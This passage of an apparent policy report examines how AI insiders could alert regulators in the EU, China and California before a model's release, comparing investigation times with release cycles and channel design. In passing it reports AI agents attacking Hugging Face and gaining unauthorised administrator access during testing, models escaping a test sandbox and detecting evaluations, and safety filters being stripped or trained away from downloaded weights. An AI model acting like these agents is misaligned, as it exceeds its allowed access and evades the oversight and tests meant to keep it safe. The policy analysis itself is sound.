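The Office would still need the company's cooperation to get evidence from abroad, and it could also have difficulty collecting a fine. Courts in EU countries can enforce a Commission fine against assets there, but California's statute on foreign judgments excludes fines, and a Chinese court seems unlikely to enforce one. The Commission has leverage mainly over companies that want to keep their European customers.

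In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority showed how quickly a European regulator can use that leverage. It asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek how it handled personal data, and the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. Two days after announcing its questions, the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. This was a privacy case in which the authority had an obvious breach to cite if the company would not answer, whereas a claim about pathogens would require much more checking.

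People in Europe may already have some evidence about a foreign model. The European Commission describes the whistleblower tool as open to people professionally connected to "providers or deployers", so an employee of a European bank that uses a Chinese model may be able to report on the model. The employee could probably describe how the model behaves, but not what its developer knew before release.

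### An engineer at a Chinese developer

Suppose an engineer in China finds that his company's model, which Europeans can already buy, helps people make pathogens. He has official channels at home. China's Cybersecurity Law lets anyone report conduct that endangers cybersecurity to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the telecoms authorities or the police. The recipient must deal with the report promptly or pass it to the right authority, and must keep the reporter's details confidential. The Data Security Law has a similar provision. The 2023 rules on generative AI let users of a service report breaches, and the engineer is presumably a user of his company's product.

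Chinese regulators also have more control over a launch than California's. A company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm. In practice these requirements work much like a licence, and the Cyberspace Administration of China can suspend services that break the rules. An insider's report could in principle reach officials while they are still deciding whether to accept the registration.

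Chinese regulators' checks have focused on illegal and politically sensitive content, so they might not treat an ordinary-looking virology answer as urgent. China's 2023 rules on generative AI also exclude companies that develop or use it without offering it to the public in mainland China. The rules might therefore not cover a model used only inside a company or sold only in Europe.

The engineer's job would be less well protected than his ability to report. In 2019 the State Council, China's cabinet, told agencies to set up systems for whistleblowers and internal informants, with large rewards and strict protection for people who report serious violations or major hidden risks. That instruction to officials gives him no clear claim against his employer. China's crime of retaliating against whistleblowers applies to state officials who abuse their power, not to private managers. If his company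 dismissed him unlawfully, he could seek his job back or double severance pay, which the law caps for high earners.

Reporting to Brussels would be far more dangerous. The Data Security Law forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without official approval. Illegally giving trade secrets to a foreign organisation can bring up to five years in prison, or more in serious cases. The maximum for state secrets is much higher, and even an unmarked document can count as one if he should have known that it concerned national security. Test results from an ordinary commercial model are more likely to be trade secrets than state secrets, but he could not be sure, especially if his company worked for the army.

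China's 2021 rules on software vulnerabilities add another risk by forbidding people to pass unpublished flaws to anyone abroad except the product's maker. Chinese authorities also evidently expect to hear about such flaws first. Later in 2021, the industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months after the company told the maintainers of Log4j, a widely used American-run software tool, about a serious flaw without promptly telling the ministry.

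The AI Office's anonymous tool accepts reports in any EU language, according to the European Commission, so he could write in English. But the tool could not hide that he had copied files from a work computer. If the Office acted on his report, the same data law would also hinder it, because his company might need Beijing's approval to hand over logs stored in China. The Commission could treat a refusal as a breach and restrict the model in Europe.

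He could also write to California. SB 53 does not exclude foreign developers, but the state would have to show that a California court had authority over the company, deliver legal papers in China and then collect any penalty there, and it is unlikely to do any of this within weeks.

### Models that anyone can download

When the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5, Anthropic could switch the model off because it ran on computers that the company or its partners controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control, because anyone with suitable hardware can download them and run a copy that doesn't depend on the developer's servers.

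A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, occupies about a terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to download at a gigabit per second. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people had already saved and shared them.

A regulator can still order the developer to stop distributing the weights and ask hosting sites to delete them. Most businesses would probably comply, which would limit the model's spread. But people who want the model for the uses the regulator wants to prevent are among the most likely to keep a copy.

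Finishing the evaluator's filter would not solve the problem if her company planned to publish the model's weights. Such a filter is usually separate software that checks questions and answers on the company's servers, so anyone running their own copy of the model can leave it out. Users can also retrain a downloaded model to answer questions it used to refuse. The evaluator would have to use her report to challenge the decision to publish the weights at all, and succeed before anyone downloaded them.

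The AI Act exempts makers of free and open-source models from appointing an authorised representative unless the model poses systemic risk, so the AI Office may have no local contact for a model whose danger nobody has yet recognised.

After publication, outsiders no longer need an insider for access. AISI could run the pathogen tests on its own copy without asking the company. An insider could still tell AISI which tests to run and whether the company had known the results. This would help officials warn possible targets and deal with the company's next model.

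### Sharing reports between governments

Financial regulators have formal ways to share information from whistleblowers. US law lets the SEC share even information that identifies the whistleblower with foreign securities and law enforcement authorities that promise to keep it confidential. No comparable arrangement appears to exist for AI insiders' reports.

Under SB 53, California's Attorney General may send a covered employee's report to certain named bodies, none of them foreign. The EU AI Office refers reports outside its remit to member states, according to AIWI, so those reports stay within the EU. If the evaluator wants both offices to know about the filter, she should write to each herself.

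The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The channel is for governments, so an insider could not use it directly, though a government could in principle base an alert on an insider's report. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a way for each side to tell the other about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Under this arrangement, a Chinese engineer's warning would reach the US government only if the Chinese government chose to send it.

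The threshold for an alert is also unsettled. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an agent breaking into websites in either country could be a trigger. Neither description would cover an unfinished filter.

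Triolo also said that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major developers to report serious incidents. China already has some of these, since its cybersecurity rules generally give companies four hours to report a serious incident. American developers send their SB 53 notices to California, not to the federal officials who would operate the channel. Until that changes, an insider might be the first to tell the federal government about an incident that it should report through the channel.

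The channel may not be working yet. Bessent did not say in his 10 November remarks whether it was operational, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). The leaders promised greater cooperation on AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November but made no major breakthrough, The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next official dialogue, and neither government appears to have announced since then that the channel is open.

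Investor Stephen Wu told AFP that the real questions were how the two governments would define an incident and "who sits at each end", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Who sits at the Chinese end would matter a great deal to the engineer. If he had told the Americans about an accident his company was hiding, and Washington used the channel to ask Beijing about it, Chinese officials would want to know where the information came from.

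## Investigation times compared with model release cycles

Foreign evidence and foreign courts add weeks to a case. The evaluator and her employer are both in California, but her report could still come too late. She has 21 days before the launch. Whether that is enough depends on how fast officials work and how early an insider can know about a danger before a release.

### How often new models come out

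Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, lists the release dates of most models up to June 2026. This table adds later releases and shows the number of days between releases.

| OpenAI | Days since the last | Anthropic | Days since the last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February | | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February | |
| GPT-5.4, 5 March | 28 | Claude Opus 4.7, 16 April | 70 |
| GPT-5.5, 23 April | 49 | Claude Opus 4.8, 28 May | 42 |
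| GPT-5.6, 26 June (selected partners) | 64 | Claude Fable 5, 9 June | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra, early September | About 70 | Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September | 84 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November | About 75 | Claude Fable 5.2, 9 November | 69 |

The average interval between the releases in the table is 57 days for OpenAI and 55 for Anthropic. The actual intervals were shorter because the table omits some releases, such as Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 in February and its Opus 5 and 5.5 later in the year.

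*OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work* (Riley, 2026) reported the model's launch on 17 November, the day after California sued OpenAI. The suit concerns development and testing, so it was not an attempt to stop the launch.

Epoch AI also combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single index of how capable each model is. It found that 17 models led the index in turn between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. The longest lasted 98 days, whereas GPT-4 had earlier led for 352 days. Epoch counts any higher score as a change of leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error, so clear leads probably last somewhat longer.

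California took 118 days to sue OpenAI. As of June, no model since GPT-4 had led the index for that long. If the evaluator's company has a model that is about to take the lead, waiting three weeks for the filter would use up about 43% of the roughly seven weeks the model could expect to stay there.

### Internal use before a release

An insider can report a danger only after seeing some sign of it, and the first signs will often appear when staff begin to test or use a new model. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, note that Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February. The company announced the model on 7 April, 42 days later. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months.

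Delaney and colleagues think these periods have become shorter since GPT-4, but companies often do not publish them. They cite three weeks of outside safety testing for GPT-5, though that is only how long METR had the model. OpenAI may have used it for longer. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025, since updated) adds that Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have used Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 internally before releasing them.

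Someone who saw a danger on the first day of internal use would therefore have had six weeks to get regulators to act on Mythos Preview and about six months on GPT-4. The evaluator has less time because she can't know that the company will launch without the filter until it has chosen a launch date.

Developers' regular reports to the state may not give an earlier warning. SB 53 requires large developers to send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. Mythos Preview's 42 days of internal use could fall entirely between two quarterly summaries.

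### The calculation

Suppose an insider reports a danger L days before a release. Officials can act in time only if

triage + checking + evidence + order < L

where each term is the number of days that step takes. If officials check the claim while the company collects its records, only the longer of those two steps counts. Any days she spends finding a lawyer come off L before the agency has done anything.

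Alabama announced its subpoena 34 days after OpenAI admitted its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack. If a company answered such a subpoena within a week and a judge took another week to issue an order, the process would take 48 days. The report would have to arrive at least that long before a launch for the order to come in time. For Mythos Preview, that deadline would have fallen six days before Anthropic's staff got the model.

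### The evaluator's three weeks

This table gives a best case, in days, for each of the three bodies. The numbers are assumptions about what a well-prepared agency could do, and no agency has yet done it.

| Step | California | EU AI Office | SEC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triage | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Checking the claim | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Getting the company's evidence | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Order or binding promise | 5 | 7 | No power over a launch |
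| Total | 17 | 17 | 9, without an order |

The California column assumes that a lawyer reads the letter almost at once, that somebody who understands the pathogen test is free that week, that the company answers a narrow subpoena in six days, and that a judge grants a temporary order in five days. The state may have someone who understands the test, since Attorney General Bonta announced in late 2025 that he planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). Even if all these assumptions held, the order would come a day after the launch if the evaluator took five days to find a lawyer.

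In a bad case, California would repeat its timetable against OpenAI, taking 71 days to issue a subpoena and waiting 47 more without receiving a full answer. An order could then come no earlier than 97 days after the launch. By then the company would probably have released another model, so the state's evidence would be about the previous one.

A model released during an investigation may behave quite differently from the one being investigated. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed environment for testing), most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5, from June, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, and Mythos 5.2, from November, did so in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If officials had spent those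 five months investigating Mythos 5, Anthropic could have replied that its current model rarely did this. Officials could have answered that Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that it was in a test than other recent Claude models did, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

The EU's 17 days end with the Commission making a company's promise binding, which requires the company to cooperate. In a bad case, the Office would take 20 days to decide that it had jurisdiction and then ask questions for three months, as it has done with OpenAI and Anthropic since August. That is about 112 days without a decision.

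At best, a phone call from the SEC persuades the company to finish the filter. In a bad case, nothing visible happens for years, as with the 2024 complaint about OpenAI's contracts. Reporting earlier would not give the SEC any power over the launch.

### What each body has done so far

| Body | Usual duration | Fastest known action | Power to halt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California Attorney General | No deadline or published average | Announced an investigation of OpenAI within 47 days and served a subpoena after 71 | Court injunction, untested against a launch |
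| EU AI Office | Feedback to the reporter in three months, or six in exceptional cases | Sent formal requests 22 days after its powers began | Can restrict or withdraw a model, clearly so only once it is on the EU market |
| SEC | Not published | Sent OpenAI a subpoena within 44 days of its board removing Altman | Can hold up a share offering but not a model |
| FTC | Not published | Sent demands for documents about three weeks or more after opening its inquiry | Court injunction against a deceptive or unfair practice |
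| Commerce Department | No set procedure | Restricted Fable 5 three days after its launch | Licence requirement for foreign users, on doubtful legal grounds |
| NRC | Six months for a simple concern | Can act on an urgent danger before its review board meets | Can order a reactor to shut down |
| FAA | No deadline, but 61 days for Barnett's complaint | Grounded 737 MAX 9s the day after the door-plug accident | Can withhold certificates and ground aircraft |

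The FAA and the Commerce Department acted fastest, and neither had to persuade a judge first. A regulator that must go to court will struggle to act as quickly. The FAA could cite an aircraft that had failed. The Commerce Department's order is more encouraging for an insider because it followed a technical finding by researchers at Amazon rather than a disaster. But both agencies acted on products that people were already using.

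### The Theranos laboratory

In September 2015, Erika Cheung, who had worked in the laboratory of the blood-testing company Theranos, complained to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which regulates medical laboratories. CMS inspectors reportedly arrived at the laboratory in Newark, California, a few days later.

It is less certain that her complaint caused the visit. Theranos called it a "scheduled survey", and laboratories of this kind have routine inspections about every two years. FDAnews' *Theranos, Inc* (2015) records that another regulator, the Food and Drug Administration, had already inspected the company from 25 August to 16 September and noted devices that the company should have listed but had not. Still, someone who had worked in the laboratory could tell inspectors which tests and records to look at.

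Whatever prompted CMS to inspect Theranos, it had several advantages that an AI regulator lacks. A laboratory needs a federal certificate to test patients' samples, and in return it must let inspectors in during working hours. The inspectors were specialists with written standards to check against, and they did not need a court order or the company's agreement. If Theranos did not fix the problems they found, it could face fines of up to $10,000 a day, monitors in the laboratory, suspension of its certificate and the loss of Medicare payments (Nusca, 2016).

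With similar powers, an inspector could visit the evaluator's company in the first week, read her test results and ask an engineer to show that the filter worked. SB 53 does not give California this right of entry, and the EU apparently doesn't have it either when it investigates a model itself.

CMS took much longer to reach a penalty. FDAnews' *CMS Rebukes Theranos for Deficiencies at California Laboratory* reports that a CMS survey on 20 November found "immediate jeopardy", meaning an urgent danger to patients, in the laboratory's blood-cell testing. CMS wrote to the company about this on 25 January 2016. Dark Daily (2016) reported that on 18 March CMS proposed sanctions, including a ban that would affect the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, and the company's president, Ramesh Balwani. That was 119 days after the survey, almost exactly as long as California took to sue OpenAI.

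The finding of immediate jeopardy required Theranos to start correcting the problem long before the sanctions. But patients were already receiving its test results when Cheung complained, so even a visit within days could only have limited the harm.

### When the danger comes before the release

Regulators who act in time to delay a launch can still be too late, because some dangers arise before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days during a test, according to IBTimes UK. The best cases above allow almost that long for triage alone. California also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

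To prevent an accident in testing, officials have to act before the test begins. An engineer who learns on Wednesday that a risky test will start on Monday without live monitoring has an L of five days, too short for any of the three bodies even in the best case. An insider has more time if she reports a standing practice. The OpenAI employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring did so months before the attack, because they were concerned about how the company ran its tests in general. A report like theirs also stays useful after the company replaces the model.

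If a dangerous model is already in internal use, L is zero and officials can only shorten the exposure. Suppose the company would have used the model for another 180 days and the agency stops it after 48. If the risk is the same every day, this removes 73% of the total risk over the 180 days. But if somebody steals the model's weights on day 10, stopping internal use on day 48 does nothing about the stolen copy.

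Some of the most capable models may never be released to the public, so an agency that waits for a launch before acting might never act. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that half of the 20 researchers who clearly answered the question expected companies to keep models that can do AI research internal, while only 20% expected companies to release them. One researcher thought a company would use its best model to train cheaper ones and sell those. The sample is small, but Anthropic similarly gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners and said it did not plan a general release.

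Holding back a release can also reduce safety. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have written that a safer future is one where "power is broadly distributed", so that more people can help society prepare, according to the Los Angeles Times. This view serves OpenAI's interest in selling AI models, but it has some merit if otherwise only the developer's own staff would use the model. It is a much weaker argument against delaying a release for a few weeks to work on a filter that would reduce a pathogen risk.

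### Interim orders, later fixes and voluntary delays

The calculation is too strict if officials can get a short delay first and the full evidence afterwards. A temporary court order would let California do this. The state could go to a judge with the company's framework and the evaluator's sworn statement, then demand the company's records once the launch was on hold. In the best case, triage, checking and the order take 11 days in total, which leaves ten days to spare.

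The judge would be deciding on weaker evidence, so more of these orders would be mistakes. If the evaluator turned out to be wrong, her company would have lost about 29% of a typical lead to a 14-day pause. She would probably also have to give up her anonymity, at least to the court and the company's lawyers, because a judge is unlikely to stop a launch based on claims from someone nobody can question. California has not yet shown how quickly it could get such an order in an AI case.

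A late order may still help if the model runs on the company's own servers. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 on the government's order and brought it back with a new filter less than three weeks later. Companies also routinely adjust such filters. Fable 5.2 blocks about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 did, and an older model answers the ones it blocks. The evaluator's company might be able to launch on time by sending every biology question to an older model until a more precise filter is ready.

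If an order came on day 40, the public would have had the unfiltered model for 19 days. That may be tolerable if the fault mostly produces bad advice. It is much worse if the model answers dangerous questions about pathogens, because the company cannot take back an answer that somebody has already saved, and one person could be enough to cause a disaster.

The quickest remedy may be to ask the company to wait. An official could do that on the third day, before anyone had settled the legal questions. OpenAI did limit its first release of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request. Outside testers might help the two sides agree on whether the filter is necessary. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design all tested the model behind Fable 5.2 before its release, so for some models, people outside the company could already answer that question within days.

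A company is more likely to agree to a short delay than a long one, especially if a competitor is about to release something better. One more week for the filter would use up about 14% of a typical lead, and three months would be longer than the entire lead. The evaluator should therefore say in her letter how long the engineers think they need, so the official who calls her company can ask for that many days.

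## Whether the channels give warning or only reassurance

The evaluator's best hope may be that an official phones her company and asks it to wait, though no law requires anyone to make that call. A reporting channel might make the call more likely, or it might mainly persuade people that someone would make it.

### Two views of a weak channel

Suppose an AI company's evaluator writes to the Attorney General's office about a pathogen test, but nobody there can interpret the test, has to reply, or can halt the launch without a judge. One view is that such a channel does harm. It lets legislators tell voters, and the company tell its customers, that AI insiders have somewhere to go. The evaluator waits for a reply that may never come and doesn't try the board member, senator or journalist who might have acted. Without the channel, she would have looked for a better route on the first day, and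 the public would have worried more.

Several critics make parts of this argument. Bullock and Arnold (2025) warn in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that without a clear chain of command for handling reports, critical information might be "underutilized or ignored". Luskin thinks SB 53's narrow definitions make it "all but unusable" for whistleblowers. Ganz and Koch object that the Act relies on employees to risk their careers by reporting imminent dangers that companies can keep to themselves. But none of them concludes that California would be better off without a channel, and they all want a stronger one.

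The opposite view is that even a weak channel is worth having. A company may behave better if it knows that its staff can write to a prosecutor, whatever the prosecutor's technical skills. A dated letter also preserves evidence. If somebody used the evaluator's model to make a pathogen next year, her letter would show what she had told her manager before the launch. A letter can also alert officials to test results that they would not otherwise know to demand.

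The Institute for Law & AI expects AI whistleblowers to remain a key source of information however good the government's other sources become. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, Ganz and Koch (2026) cite an estimate that whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. Fraud usually leaves records that an accountant can check, so the share of dangerous AI models that whistleblowers uncover could be quite different. Ganz and Koch also see an indirect benefit in SB 53, because handling reports may force California to build technical expertise it barely has.

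There is little direct evidence that weak channels divert insiders. In Beri and Baker's sample, half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83% made their last report to an outsider. These people kept going when one route failed. However, the sample leaves out anyone who gave up after the first attempt, the people a weak channel would have diverted. The survey in which no lab employee had much confidence in the government suggests that staff would be hard to reassure. The public, which knows less about these offices, is probably easier to reassure.

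Diversion would be a bigger problem if the official channel were the only protected one. The Institute for Law & AI notes that such a rule could ease companies' worries about trade secrets. But an insider whose report had led to no action would then have to choose between staying silent and losing her protection. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) presents AIWI's proposal to protect people who go public after other channels have failed. In a guide from the same month, Ganz and Koch advise against this because it would be unprecedented in the United States. They also co-wrote the paper containing the proposal, so even the channel's closest observers have not settled what an insider should do when it fails.

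### Procedures that satisfy the law in form

Sociologists of law have long discussed the idea that a procedure can reassure people without helping them. *The endogeneity of legal regulation* (Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger, 1999) examined the grievance procedures that American employers set up for discrimination complaints. "Endogeneity" here means that the organisations a law regulates help decide what the law requires.

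Lauren Edelman's 2016 book *Working Law* describes how compliance can become symbolic. Personnel managers and lawyers first promote a grievance procedure as the way to comply with a vague law. Employers adopt it to reduce their costs and to show that they are complying. Once the procedure is common, judges begin to treat it as a sign of fairness. An employer can then satisfy the law by having a procedure, whether or not it helps anyone who complains. Symbolic compliance is most likely where the law is ambiguous, nobody has a clear measure of results, and lawyers or consultants interpret the rules for companies.

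SB 53 requires a "reasonable" internal channel, but the Institute for Law & AI points out that it does not explain what makes a channel reasonable, and that a company's own lawyers might run it. If every large developer adopted the same web form, monitored by its legal department, a court might well accept the form as reasonable because everyone used it.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act could have a similar problem. The bill protects a report about a danger if the company has failed "to appropriately respond" to it. Gitau and colleagues warn that an employer could point to any response, however cosmetic, and argue that the law does not protect the worker. They would delete the phrase. If it stays, the evaluator's company might defend itself partly by citing her manager's assurance that somebody was handling the problem.

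In *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs*, Dobbin and Kalev (2019) studied the effects of these programmes using data on 805 companies over 32 years. Harassment drives women to quit, so a programme that reduces it should increase the share of managers who are women. But companies that introduced grievance procedures had fewer women managers afterwards. Surveys suggest this is partly because the procedures provoke retaliation. Companies did better with training that treated managers as victims' allies. In surveys of federal workers, 42% of women reported recent harassment in both 1980 and 1987, and 44% did in 1994. By then, four-fifths of workers knew how to file a grievance. The rate may have stayed high partly because people became more willing to call an incident harassment.

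Other internal channels seem to work better. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 listed US companies and concluded that a high number of reports usually means managers are trying to deal with problems early, not that the company is worse. This does not prove that the channels prevented anything, because well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid trouble for other reasons.

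All this research is about companies' own channels, so applying it to a regulator is an inference, but a plausible one. An agency could open a hotline, acknowledge each message and publish a yearly count without anyone examining a model.

### A channel with money and penalties behind it

Berger and Lee tested whether a government channel changes what companies do. They studied the SEC's award programme, which began in 2011. It applied to all listed US companies at almost the same time, so there was no obvious group of unaffected companies to compare them with.

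State law provided a comparison group. By 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia had False Claims Acts that covered financial fraud and let whistleblowers share in the proceeds. If the pension fund of one of those states owned shares in a company, accounting fraud at that company could count as fraud against the state. These companies therefore already faced a risk from paid whistleblowers before 2011, when other companies first faced it. If the SEC's programme deterred fraud, the newly exposed companies should have improved more than those already at risk.

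Berger and Lee measured the likelihood of fraud with the F-score, an estimate, based on a company's accounts, of how likely it is to be manipulating them. Relative to the companies that state laws already covered, the newly exposed ones became 12% to 22% less likely to commit fraud. A 10% chance of manipulation, for example, would have fallen to roughly 8% or 9%. Using another team's estimate that 11.2% of large listed companies commit fraud, Berger and Lee calculate that the programme prevented fraud at about 1.9% of large listed companies.

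The F-score measures suspicious accounts, not proven fraud, and the comparison is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Still, the result is fairly good evidence that a channel can deter misconduct even at companies that nobody reports.

Berger and Lee's study is weaker evidence for California's channel. It found that the state laws deterred more fraud when they offered whistleblowers more money. SB 53 offers no reward, and some of the dangers it covers involve no lawbreaking, so a company may have much less to fear from a report.

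A similar study of AI would be very hard because SB 53 began to apply to all the large developers on the same day, there are only a few of them, and there is no equivalent of the F-score for missing safeguards. For now, the offices' performance is the best available evidence.

### Five tests of a channel

The table applies five tests to three of the bodies that the evaluator might write to.

| Test | California Attorney General | EU AI Office | SEC |
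| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reports received | Unknown before the first yearly summary | No published count known | About 27,000 a year on all subjects |
| Time to first technical review | No figure known | No figure known | No figure known |
| Share investigated | No figure known | No figure known | Not in its 2025 report |
| Changes made | None publicly linked to a report | None publicly linked to a report | None known from an AI safety report |
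| Reporter told the result | No duty to reply | Promises feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases | Usually keeps investigations confidential |

The office can easily publish the number of reports it receives, but readers may misinterpret that number. A high number can partly reflect publicity, as it did with reports about Boeing after the door-plug accident. A low number might mean that the labs are safe, or that staff distrust the office or have never heard of it.

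The most useful measure is probably time to first technical review, which runs from when a report arrives to when someone who understands the subject has read it. This time depends mainly on the agency. If it is usually more than 21 days, the channel could not have helped the evaluator, however many reports it received.

The share of reports that an office investigates will be an unreliable measure while there are few reports. An office that investigates half of all reports on average has almost a one in five chance of investigating at least four of the next five. An outside auditor could avoid this problem by sending the office a few realistic test reports each year and timing the response, as long as the auditor revealed the test before anyone contacted a company.

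The changes that reports lead to matter most but are the hardest to trace. If a phone call persuades the evaluator's company to finish the filter, there will be no lawsuit to count, so the agency would have to record what it asked for and what the company did next. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which Koch founded, describes an insider whose safety reports to US regulators contributed to a recall of 2 million vehicles. A recall is easy to count, but that case involved a regulator with the power to order one.

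Telling the reporter the result helps her decide whether to go elsewhere, so a quick refusal would serve her better than a long silence. If the Attorney General's office declined her report on the fifth day, she would have 16 days to try the FTC or the EU AI Office.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, publishes some of these figures. According to its *Prescribed Persons Annual Report 2024/25* (2025), the FCA assessed 1,131 new reports that year and acted on more than half of those it received. It reviewed and closed 46%, up from 19% the year before. "Action" could mean anything from a phone call to a fine, so the share of reports acted on would be more useful if the FCA broke it down by type of action.

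### What California's first summary can show

From January 2027, the Attorney General must send the Legislature a yearly summary, which will be the first official evidence of how covered employees have used SB 53. The summary can omit reports the office has not reviewed and, as Luskin notes, must omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, an employee's confidentiality, public safety or national security.

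The summary could leave out both the channel's failures and its successes. Suppose six covered employees wrote to the office, staff reviewed four of the letters, and one of those four led a company to add a safeguard. The summary might then describe four reports about catastrophic risk, and legislators would not learn that two letters were still unread or that one had led to a safeguard.

A summary that lists some reports would at least show that insiders use the channel, and a good description of their subjects might reveal a common worry. It probably could not show whether the dangers were real, how quickly an expert looked at them or whether anybody delayed a launch in response. A summary that lists no reports would be even harder to interpret, because insiders may not have sent any or their reports may have gone unread.

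The office has to be vague about some things, because there are so few large developers that a line about "one report on biological safeguards" might let the evaluator's company identify her. But it could safely publish how many reports it received, how many days a technical review typically took to begin, and how many times it asked a company for records. The Act does not appear to forbid this.

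A stricter legal duty would not guarantee better information. British law requires most regulators that receive whistleblowers' reports to publish how many they received, how many they took further action on, and the outcomes. Protect, a British whistleblowing charity, reviewed four years of these publications and found that too many regulators gave little or no information about what they had done.

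### Repairs and the risk of false reports

Ganz and Koch want agencies to have technical expertise, meet clear deadlines and publish how many cases they receive, how those cases end and how long they take. They also write that having an agency with the power to act is at least as important as strong protections. Their guide does not propose a temporary hold on a release or a duty to explain inaction, but both would address weaknesses that the evaluator faces.

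Any fix that makes reports more powerful also makes false reports more powerful. Beri and Baker argue that compliance depends on how often false reports succeed, not on how many arrive. If regulators often punished companies because of false reports, a company could expect punishment whether or not it followed the rules, so it would have less reason to follow them.

Ganz and Koch point to the EU Directive's deadlines, but feedback after three months would not help the evaluator. An AI office would need a much shorter deadline for urgent cases, perhaps three working days for a technical review when a report includes a launch date.

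The main drawback of the deadline is that the agency must keep somebody available, including during holidays, while other cases wait. A malicious reporter could invent a launch date to jump the queue, or use a chatbot to send hundreds of plausible letters with made-up test scores. Staff could also meet the deadline with a form letter, in which case the agency itself would be complying only symbolically. To meet the deadline, a named specialist should therefore have to record what she checked.

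Hiring technical staff to be on call is expensive. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median total pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. Three specialists at that rate would cost about $1.7 million a year. If they handled ten reports a year, each report would cost nearly $170,000, though the specialists could also help with other AI cases. A state could pay less by borrowing academics for a few days at a time, but it would have to check whether they owned shares in a developer or hoped to work for one.

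This is the only one of the four repairs that clearly reduces the danger from false reports, because a specialist is more likely to notice that a test result makes no sense. An advice service could also catch some sincere mistakes earlier. Beri and Baker suggest one to help insiders judge whether they have reasonable cause to report. AIWI already offers something similar through Third Opinion, which lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information.

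An official who has to explain not acting on a report will find it harder to ignore a good one. The evaluator would also learn from the explanation what was missing. If the office replied that it could not tell whether the filter was mandatory, she could send the relevant page of the framework the same day.

A short explanation of why the office won't act on a report might take a lawyer and a specialist a few hours, which is practical for ten reports a year but not for the SEC's 27,000. A company might also plant a false report to learn from the explanation what officials already knew, and a persistent liar could use each explanation to improve the next attempt. The office could limit both risks by choosing from a few standard reasons, such as insufficient evidence or lack of authority, and by answering repeated claims only once.

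A temporary hold on release would help the evaluator most, since it would give officials time they do not have now. It would also have the greatest drawbacks, because the company could lose part of its lead over competitors and customers would have to wait for a product that might be safe.

The number of mistaken holds would depend on how carefully officials checked reports first. Suppose one report in five is sound, roughly the share of reactor concerns that the NRC substantiates. If every report led to a hold, four holds out of five would be unnecessary. Suppose instead that a specialist checks each report first and passes 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the unfounded ones. Out of 100 reports, 18 sound ones and 16 unfounded ones would lead to holds. Slightly more than half of the holds would then be justified, but the specialist would also have rejected two reports of real dangers.

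Holds are the measure most likely to attract malicious reports, because a competitor's ally or an angry former employee could use one to disrupt a launch. The law could require a sworn statement, punish people who knowingly lie, and end the hold after seven days unless a judge extends it. Honest mistakes should not be punished, because people like the evaluator might then decide that reporting was too risky. A company would also need a quick way to challenge the hold with its own evidence. If another team had already built an adequate safeguard, the company could show it to the specialist and might get its launch back on schedule within a day or two.
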